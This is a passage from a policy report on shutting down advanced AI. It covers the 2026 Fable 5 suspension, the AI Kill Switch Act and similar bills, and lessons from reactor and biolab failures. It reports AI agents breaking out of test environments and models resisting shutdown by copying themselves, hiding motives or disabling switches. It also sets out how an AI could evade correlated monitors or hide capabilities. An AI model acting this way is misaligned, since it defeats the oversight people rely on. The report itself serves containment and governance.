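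Missing a few copies could undo all of it. Suppose that an AI has infected 10,000 machines and engineers clean 99.9% of them during a shutdown. Ten infected machines remain. If the number doubles every hour after the internet returns, then ten hours later it is:

10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240

The AI would have regained its former reach in less than half a day. The people fighting it would already have suffered through the shutdown and might not agree to another.

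Reconnecting gradually would reduce this risk, and might resemble what happened in Iran. After the January shutdown, the government allowed a list of approved services and blocked most others. When access returned in May, traffic initially peaked at 40% of the year's highest level, and over 90% of web requests came from Tehran, according to Cloudflare. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) described the country as still far from fully online on June 5.

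In an AI emergency, authorities could open connections one network at a time, watch for signs of the AI, and close them again if it reappeared. They would have to choose the approved services carefully. Iran's January list included ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A surviving harness might use ChatGPT as its new model and GitHub to store copies of itself.

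## The shutdown orders and bills of 2026

Disconnecting an AI is much easier when one company runs the model on servers it controls and is willing to obey an order. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for every customer after an order from the US government. Since then, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed rules to ensure that companies can shut down their models and to settle who may order them to do so.

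### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, it was the first model of the "Mythos class" that ordinary customers could use. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners because of its hacking abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order that restricts who may have access to a sensitive technology. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic mentioned no deadline, but announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

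The government had not asked for a full suspension, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. Anthropic said only that this was necessary to ensure compliance, and eWeek added that the company could not separate users by nationality in real time. That is plausible, because an online account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which would distinguish a French engineer living in Texas from an American one.

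In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to be able to restrict access by users' nationality. With these controls, companies could obey a similar order without disconnecting everyone, though they would have to collect more personal information.

Fable 5 was off for about 18 days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and most customers could presumably switch back to one of them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

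The suspension is good evidence that a cooperative company can quickly withdraw a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet while it runs on servers the company owns or rents. It is not evidence about copies running on someone else's machines, because the order did not concern any. It also doesn't show whether a company could shut down a model that resisted, because neither model did. The ban on foreign staff could hinder the response to a real loss of control, since it might lock out engineers who understood the system best.

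Whether the order was justified is disputed. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but its broader argument doesn't depend on these details. It argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would have to withdraw nearly all of them.

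Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was set out in law, had clear rules and was based on technical facts. Six weeks later, two members of Congress proposed such a process.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company running the system must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would exempt systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

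If the revenue test applies to each model separately, rather than to all of a company's models together, a company's newest and probably most capable model would be exempt until at least the next January. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because it did not yet exist. The Department of Homeland Security could clarify how the test applies when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill's passage and every year after that.

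A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running (the bill calls this stopping inference)
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An official whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to order one, particularly if a hospital uses the model.

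The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers and creates no universal switch in a government building.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's wording is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Waiting for that much harm would be far too late, but the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The bill also counts sabotage of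 a shutdown order, hiding from a monitoring system, and loss of control, which it defines as the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

That definition is much broader than the one Bengio and colleagues use, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under the bill, an AI that rewrote one of its safety rules without permission could qualify even if an engineer reversed the change in a minute. The broader definition helps officials act early, but it also makes mistakes more likely. It is unclear whether the jailbreak behind the June order would have qualified, because the goal apparently came from a user, not the AI.

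The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) observed that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that prompted it. Developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests without reporting each case to the government, but it would make more sense for the exclusion to end as soon as an AI leaves the test environment.

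Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. An AI could do a lot in that time, and the secretary can't order a shutdown without knowing about the incident.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. Keeping the weights helps investigators and allows the model to be restored if the order was a mistake. But the dangerous system also still exists, so the company would need to store the weights where no other AI agent could reach them.

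### A switch that nobody has to test

The most serious weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act is that it does not require companies to test their switches routinely. The department checks compliance only after issuing an emergency order, so a switch could get its first full test during an emergency. Emergency power-off buttons in data centers have the same weakness.

A company could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch could discover a fault on the day of the emergency and argue that it had 30 days to fix it.

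How much the fines would matter depends on the size of the company. One that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not pay $20 million a day for long. For a company earning $50 billion a year:

$50 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $137 million per day

$20 million ÷ $137 million ≈ 15%

If the model brought in more than 15% of that company's revenue, shutting it down could cost more in lost sales than the fine for refusing. Vermeer's worry that operators may not find it rational to use their own switch would then apply even under a direct order. The department could also ask the attorney general to take a company to court, which a large company might fear more than the fine.

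By October 19 the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party will control the House in the new Congress.

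### Leaving the decision to the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, instead proposed letting companies decide when to shut down their own models. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Kennedy was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little or no human input.

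On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared the mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analyzing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add delay. Since the Senate never voted on the bill itself, the episode is weak evidence of how much support it has.

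A fairly simple answer to Paul's worry about scope is to set thresholds like those in the House bill. A small company's prescription software would fall well below them. It might still stop working if it depended on a large model that the government had shut down, which is a good reason to require backups for medical uses.

Leaving the decision to companies avoids the risk that an official will shut down a model for political reasons. But it doesn't address Vermeer's concern about reluctant operators, so Kennedy's approach would work best alongside strong liability for harm an AI causes.

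### California's order and what followed

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that required state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible for the most advanced AI models (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The order did not impose a kill switch, though many headlines connected it with one. It revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

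Newsom seemed aware that the term was vague. He said that an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*). He asked for experts to work out the details, and five days later *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman as advisers. Nelson and Goldman had worked in the White House, and Reich and Hadfield are professors who study how to govern new technology.

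California went further than Congress on testing from the start. The order sought proposals for an independent organization to continually verify that the switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). It also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include losses of control like the one at Hugging Face, which the House bill may not cover.

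The recommendations, released on November 18, would require developers of large AI systems to show that they could shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The time limit for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Such a cap, unlike a shutdown switch, would restrict what companies build before anything has gone wrong.

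Independent testing is only useful if testers are willing to report failures. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies that might hire them again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two recommended remedies. The state could license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who were not independent enough, and officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

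None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and a bill that passed in 2027 would go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. Congress might also limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on AI developers. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

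### AI that the law cannot reach

Critics argue that a legal duty to maintain a switch would fail in the cases where people most needed one. Open-weight models are the clearest example. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot stop them. An order under the House bill would end the developer's own hosted service but leave downloaded copies running.

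Supporters can fairly reply that a law can be useful without covering every model. The June order concerned models that Anthropic hosted itself, so the company could suspend them by cutting off access. The House bill also tells Homeland Security to consider how developers make weights available when it decides which systems to cover. But a shutdown switch doesn't help once weights are published, so any rule about open weights has to take effect before then. The main question for governments is therefore whether to let developers publish the weights of the most dangerous models at all.

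Foreign computing raises a similar problem. An American company can switch off its own servers in another country, and the June suspension applied to customers everywhere. But if thieves copied the weights to a data center abroad, only the data center's owner or the local government could cut the power. The House bill lets the department investigate outside the United States only as far as existing law allows. Kennedy's requirement would apply to a foreign developer only if it wanted to sell its model to Americans.

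An agent that can switch to another company's model is harder to stop. The House bill would partly address this by requiring companies to be able to suspend a pattern of use as well as a particular account. Officials could describe how the agent behaves and ask every large company to refuse requests that match. But they might need a separate emergency order for each company, since the bill allows orders only to the company involved in an incident. The agent could also switch to a provider too small for the law to cover.

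Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says a capable model could resist a shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and reports that AI models have already tried all three. Under the House bill, an attempt to sabotage a shutdown would be enough to justify an emergency order. That provision helps only if somebody notices the attempt, and the company would still need a switch that the AI can't reach.

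### Attackers and wrongful orders

A switch that shuts down a widely used AI system would be an attractive target. A criminal could threaten to use it unless the company paid, and a hostile government could use it to disrupt every business that relied on the model. An attacker who wanted the AI to keep running could disable the switch instead.

The House bill limits this danger by leaving each company in control of its own switch, so an attacker who broke into Homeland Security would not control them all. It also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. But an attacker could still forge an emergency order, and the bill does not specify how a company should verify one. Verifying an order by telephone would take little effort if both sides had agreed on the numbers and names beforehand.

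Governments could also misuse the power or make mistakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion.

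The June suspension supports only part of Thierer's argument. It suggests he is too pessimistic about speed, at least for a hosted model, because Anthropic acted on the day the order arrived. His worry about misuse looks stronger. If Anthropic's account is right, the government ordered a popular product withdrawn over a problem that competing products shared, and gave no written explanation.

The House bill has some protection against this. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must report the reasons to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Neither appeal would automatically suspend the order, which is sensible if the AI is dangerous but means a mistaken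 shutdown could easily last a week.

These protections would apply only to orders under the new law. The bill would not prevent the government from using export controls again without showing that a covered incident had occurred. If Congress wants the safeguards to be effective, it will have to decide when officials may use older powers to achieve the same result.

Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and do no more. That seems most likely if the standard only requires a company to have a shutdown switch. Companies would find it harder to satisfy an independent tester who could choose the test date and watch the model shut down.

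### More than one switch

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a view between the bills' supporters and their critics. She thinks that overrides can help at several layers but that no single switch is enough. For example, a developer might stop a model, a cloud provider could cut off its computing power, and data center staff could open the circuit breakers.

The AI Kill Switch Act puts nearly all the responsibility on one layer, the company that offers the model. The four abilities the act requires could fail together if the company ran them through the same control software. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring at least one shutdown method that does not depend on the company's network, such as a breaker that someone at the data center can open by hand.

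## Reactors and biological laboratories: the record of layered protection

A breaker that someone can open by hand gives a data center a second way to stop an AI. How much protection it adds depends on how often the two would fail together, and data centers provide almost no evidence about that. Nuclear reactors and high-containment laboratories provide much more, because both have relied on layered protection for decades and have had accidents in which several layers failed together.

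### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core stops the reaction within seconds. In pressurized-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Cutting the current lets the rods fall in under their own weight, which engineers call a scram or a trip.

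The trip is normally automatic. Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, and a common arrangement trips the reactor if any two of four sensors read outside the safe range. A single broken sensor therefore cannot cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. The trip signal goes to two circuit breakers on the line that feeds the electromagnets, either of which can cut the current alone. Engineers call each route from signal to action a channel.

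A blackout also drops the control rods, which shuts the reactor down. The dangerous fault is a breaker that sticks closed, and the second breaker is there in case the first one does.

### The beta factor

Suppose that each of two channels fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail on the same demand is:

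0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in 1,000,000 demands

Real channels share designs, suppliers, mechanics and rooms. The simplest allowance for this is the beta factor (β), the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause striking all like channels at once. With a β of 5%, the channels fail together either because a shared cause hits both or because two separate faults coincide:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or about once in 20,000 demands

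This is about 50 times as often as independence predicts, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel of the same kind makes a coincidence of separate faults less likely but does nothing about the shared cause:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)³ ≈ 0.000050

The third channel reduces joint failures by less than 2%. Suppose the owner instead adds a crude backup that fails once in 100 demands but shares no causes of failure with the other two channels. All three then fail together about once in 2 million demands, a hundredfold reduction, even though the backup fails ten times as often as another identical channel would.

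### What US reactors have recorded

The 5% in the example is only an illustration. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimated real values from failures at American plants between 2006 and 2020. The last column of the table assumes, as above, that each part fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Failure | β for a pair | Joint failures compared with independence |
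|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 0.8% | 9 times as many |
| Diesel generator starts but stops running | 1.4% | 15 times |
| Reactor trip breaker does not open | 1.6% | 17 times |
| All equipment that fails on demand | 1.3% | 14 times |
| Extreme conditions clog cooling-water intake screens | 15% | about 150 times |

Most of these values are well below 5%, which is encouraging. The exception is the intake screens, which keep debris out of the cooling water. Debris that clogs one screen is probably reaching the next one too, so a second screen adds much less protection than a second generator does.

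The simple beta factor slightly understates the benefit of a third channel, because a shared cause does not always disable every similar part. In a group of three diesel generators, about 37% of the shared failures to start would affect all three, so adding the third generator makes losing them all roughly a third as likely. That improvement is worthwhile, though it would be a thousandfold if the generators failed independently.

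Some of these estimates are based on very few events. Ma and Kvarfordt counted about 153 independent failures of diesel generators to start, and only one common-cause failure. For trip breakers they counted seven independent failures and no common-cause ones, so the 1.6% mostly reflects experience with other equipment. Their 90% range for the breakers is about 0.004% to 6%.

Common-cause failures have also become much rarer. US plants recorded about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Ma and Kvarfordt's starting assumption for a pair of parts, before they add equipment-specific data, fell from 4% to 2% between editions. A figure from the 1990s would be too pessimistic for a modern plant, but an industry without those decades of practice may do worse than the modern figure.

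Design faults were the most common cause, followed by human error. When Ma and Kvarfordt looked only at complete failures, in which all the similar parts failed fully and at the same time, environmental causes were the most common, narrowly ahead of human error and design. Among the defenses, better maintenance would have helped most often. Diversity, such as using different brands of pump, came fourth, or third for complete failures, so it is no substitute for maintenance.

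### Salem, 1983

On February 25, 1983, the reactor at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither trip breaker opened. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, and that time too they opened only when operators tripped the reactor by hand. Control room indications and computer data showed the fault, but the staff did not notice it and restarted the reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC learned of the first failure only through the investigation of the second.

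Each breaker contained an undervoltage device, which was meant to open the breaker when the automatic signal cut the device's voltage. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the breakers failed because improper maintenance had left these devices excessively worn. Both breakers were the same model and had been maintained the same way, so the second offered little protection when the first one stuck.

The manual trip succeeded because it also used each breaker's shunt trip, which opens the breaker when it receives a current instead of when it loses one. Salem's breakers therefore already had some diversity, but the designers had not connected the automatic signal to the shunt trips. The NRC later had this connection made.

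The reactor was also at relatively low power on February 25, so it was producing less heat than usual. Thirty seconds would matter much more at full power. The NRC is concerned that the pressure after a failed trip could rupture the cooling system or distort the valves that admit emergency cooling water, and that the core could then melt.

The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in bulletins in 1977 and 1979 and a circular in 1981. In January 1983, seven weeks before the double failure, one of the two shutdown channels failed at Salem's other reactor. A single failure can reveal a shared weakness while another layer is still working, but only if someone looks for the cause.

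The Salem failure involved people as well as equipment. Mechanical parts stuck, but people had maintained them badly and then missed the first failure. Operators also had to shut the reactor down themselves. The NRC sorted the problems into equipment, operators and their procedures, and management. It fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

The NRC then required plants with similar reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. Owners had to test safety equipment after maintenance and have a procedure for analyzing every unplanned shutdown before restarting. They also had to test each trip feature separately. Separate tests matter because a test that uses both features at once succeeds if either works, so a broken undervoltage device could go unnoticed for years.

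In 1984 the NRC went further with a rule, 10 CFR 50.62. It required pressurized-water reactors to have equipment that would start the backup water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine if a trip failed. This equipment had to be of a different kind from the trip system. Reactors from two manufacturers also needed a separate way to insert the control rods. Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's did not need one, so even after the accident the NRC required less diversity at some plants than at others.

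### Fukushima, 2011

The automatic shutdown worked at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant when an earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reports in its *Accident Review* that all the control rods went into the cores of the three running reactors. But the fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of the full-power level. Pumps have to carry that heat away for days, and most of them need electricity.

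The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid by bringing down transmission towers and damaging other equipment. The emergency diesel generators started automatically, but the tsunami then flooded generators, switchboards and other equipment. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power, which runs the large pumps. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

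The plant had 13 emergency generators for six reactors. Ten were water-cooled and stood in basements. They depended on seawater pumps along the shore that only the seawall protected. Without the pumps, a generator would have overheated even in a dry basement. The other three, for Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled and didn't need the pumps.

The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 stood above the basements and stayed usable, but the water reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. At Unit 6, the air-cooled generator's switchgear stayed dry. That generator stood in a separate building, and the ground at Units 5 and 6 was about 3 meters higher than at the other four units. Workers later ran cables from the Unit 6 generator to Unit 5, and both reactors reached a stable, cold state on March 20.

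Air cooling alone was therefore not enough. Three generators were air-cooled, but two of them were useless because their electrical connections were exposed to the same danger as everything else. The one that survived also differed from the others in its location and connections. Counting only the generators would have made the plant seem very well protected.

Reactor statistics would not have given much warning either. By Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates, only about one in 9,000 failures to start in a group of eight diesel generators would involve all eight. At Fukushima, 12 of 13 generators were disabled within minutes. The statistics come from American plants and include common-cause failures only among parts of the same system at the same plant. They also leave out failures that begin in other equipment, such as a seawater pump. Analysts study floods and earthquakes separately, so a small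 beta factor does not indicate whether the site can flood.

The generators, pumps and switchgear failed because people had chosen to put them where the flood could submerge them. Maintenance could not have kept them running underwater.

### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Identical software is an extreme case of common-cause failure because copies of a program don't wear out at different rates, and if one copy gives the wrong answer to an input, the others normally will too. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta factor to software in digital reactor controls, where analysts have to look for causes specific to software.

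One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the output most of the programs agree on. If the teams make independent mistakes, the majority will rarely be wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. In a simplified missile-defense task, each program examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

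The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

For a pair of programs chosen at random, the results look like this:

one program fails: about 700 inputs in a million

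both fail, if independent: about 0.4 in a million

both fail, as measured: about 13 in a million

The measured figure is about 2% of the single-program figure, close to the beta factors for reactor hardware. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that writing the programs separately helped considerably but fell far short of making their failures independent. Some students made the same mistake. In other cases they made different mistakes that were exposed by the same difficult inputs.

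Critics objected that the programmers were students and that professionals using stricter methods might have done better. That is a reasonable objection to applying the exact numbers to a reactor, but professionals also find some parts of a problem harder than others, so their errors can't be assumed to be independent either.

### Barriers in a biological laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes must contain them continuously, whereas a reactor's trip system acts once, when a signal arrives. US guidance defines four biosafety levels. The highest, biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), is for agents such as Ebola virus that can cause fatal disease and often have no vaccine or treatment.

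The first barrier surrounds either the microbe or the worker. Staff either work through heavy gloves built into a gas-tight cabinet or wear full-body suits supplied with air at higher pressure than the room, so air blows outward if a suit tears. The room stays at lower pressure than the building around it, so a leak in the wall draws air in. People enter and leave through airlocks whose doors cannot open at the same time.

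Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters in series. Such a filter typically lets through no more than 0.03% of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. If the filters work independently, the two together let through:

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009, or about one particle in 11 million

A fire that damaged both filters, or a contractor who installed both badly, would make that figure meaningless. Electric fans keep the pressure in the room low, so these laboratories need backup power for their ventilation.

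Everything else that leaves the laboratory needs treatment. Heat or chemicals kill microbes in the wastewater, and solid waste passes through a sealed steam sterilizer with a door on each side of the barrier. Workers in protective suits take a chemical shower before they undress and an ordinary shower before they leave.

Procedures are as important as the hardware. Laboratories train staff, restrict entry, check the barriers regularly and limit the use of needles. An accidental needlestick can bypass nearly every physical layer, including filters and airlocks that are working perfectly. In 2004 a scientist at the Vector institute in Siberia accidentally pricked her hand with a syringe containing Ebola virus and died two weeks later.

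### Counting infections and escapes

No worldwide register of laboratory accidents exists, so reviewers have to search journals and news reports. One such review, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2024), reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes from laboratories. Anthrax bacteria, the SARS virus and poliovirus accounted for three escapes each.

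These totals cover laboratories of every kind. Half of the infections (154) were with a single type of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning that students handle in teaching laboratories. The totals are therefore little evidence of how well a BSL-4 laboratory works.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. A worker with a mild fever may never learn that it came from the laboratory, and an institution may prefer not to publish an embarrassing accident. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call for formal worldwide reporting. Even with a complete count of accidents, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many laboratories worked with each pathogen and how much work they did. Engineers can estimate beta factors for reactor pumps because American reactor owners have to report important failures to the NRC, but nobody can do the same for laboratory barriers.

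A count of escapes also doesn't reflect their size. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant that failed to kill the *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust, and the ventilation kept running and blew live bacteria out of the building. More than 10,000 people in the city tested positive for infection.

Failing to inactivate a pathogen can also defeat several layers, because staff then carry it past the remaining barriers. In Beijing in 2004, researchers worked with SARS virus in an ordinary laboratory after using an unreliable inactivation treatment that they had not properly checked. Nine people became infected, including relatives and a nurse who had never entered the laboratory, and one died.

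Biochemist Lynn Klotz examined US incident reports and concluded in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) that people caused between 67% and 79% of the incidents that might have exposed someone. These included spills, needle pricks and failures to follow procedures. Failures of equipment such as gloves and ventilation caused much of the rest. The division is somewhat arbitrary, because a torn glove may have been defective or overdue for replacement. Still, better filters alone would not prevent most of these incidents.

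### The drains at Pirbright

The best-documented laboratory escape of recent decades, in 2007, involved the foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs but rarely infects people. An outbreak in 2001 had already led Britain to slaughter more than 6 million animals. On August 3, 2007, the government confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the Pirbright site, where laboratories worked with the virus under Britain's strictest rules for animal diseases.

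The two main organizations on the site were the Institute for Animal Health, which did research and diagnosis, and the company Merial, which made vaccines. The virus on the farm matched a strain from the 1960s that was no longer circulating among animals. Both organizations used that strain, so the match implicated the site but not a particular laboratory. Investigators considered Merial the more likely source because it grew the virus in far larger quantities.

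Both laboratories sent wastewater through the same underground drains. A first treatment inside the buildings reduced the amount of live virus but did not reliably kill all of it. The waste then flowed through the drains to a second treatment, where caustic soda was meant to kill any remaining virus. Because the waste could still contain live virus between the two treatments, the drains were part of the containment barrier.

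The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. It concluded that the virus had probably leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by heavy rain in July. Construction vehicles then drove over the contaminated ground and carried mud off the site, along a road that passed the first infected farm.

No single failure would have caused the outbreak. If the first treatment had killed all the virus, the cracks in the drains would not have mattered, and if the drains had been sound, the second treatment would probably have killed what remained. Washing the trucks might also have prevented the outbreak. But these layers were largely separate from the filters, airlocks and cabinets inside the two laboratories, all of which the virus bypassed.

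The equipment failed, but people had known about the problem for years. Brian Spratt, a biologist who led an independent review, reported that the institute, Merial and the government had disagreed over who should pay to repair the drains. Each organization could inspect its own building and reasonably judge it well run, but the pipe they shared got less attention than anything they owned separately.

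The disease reached eight farms. In early September the government thought it had ended the outbreak, but a new case appeared days later. Iain Anderson's official review (2008) estimated that the outbreak cost the government £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Some of these lessons apply directly to AI facilities. Engineers should test each means of shutdown with the others switched off, as the NRC required after Salem. Otherwise, if they press an emergency stop and the servers shut down, they may not know whether the software command worked or only the circuit breaker did. After every real shutdown, including those that ended well, they should also find out why it happened.

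Copies of the same monitor add very little protection. If a developer runs three instances of one AI model to check the outputs of another, an output that fools one instance is likely to fool the others. Models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text and may struggle with the same cases, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Developers can measure this overlap by counting how often the monitors miss the same test attacks.

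The drains at Pirbright have counterparts in a data center. Two test environments that are otherwise well isolated may share a login system, a software update service or a gateway to the internet. If one company owns the building, another rents the servers and a third runs the tests, someone needs to be responsible for the systems they share.

The numbers are much harder to transfer. A beta factor describes causes that are not aimed at defeating the barrier, such as wear, bad design or a flood. Nobody aimed the tsunami at Fukushima because its switchgear was in the basement, or steered the virus at Pirbright towards a cracked pipe. An AI trying to escape could search for both kinds of weakness, and AI systems have already found ways out of test environments.

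In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of a million inputs, so a random input had about a 0.13% chance of causing a joint failure. An adversary who knew which inputs those were could cause one every time. Two monitors may therefore look very reliable when tested against random faults, even though a single well-chosen attack would get past both.

An adversary may also give less warning. Salem's breakers failed one at a time before they failed together, so an attentive owner could have discovered the shared weakness. An AI might hide its ability to defeat one layer until it could defeat all of them.

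Reactor data remain useful for the parts of an AI facility that the AI cannot influence. A breaker that has no network connection and is opened by hand would mostly fail for the same reasons as Salem's breakers, so the NRC's figures are a fair starting point for estimating how often it would fail. They would be a poor guide if software could also close the breaker again.

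## The 2026 breaches of AI test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during cybersecurity tests. The reports are the most direct evidence so far on how well people can contain advanced AI, because the agents were searching for a way to reach a goal.

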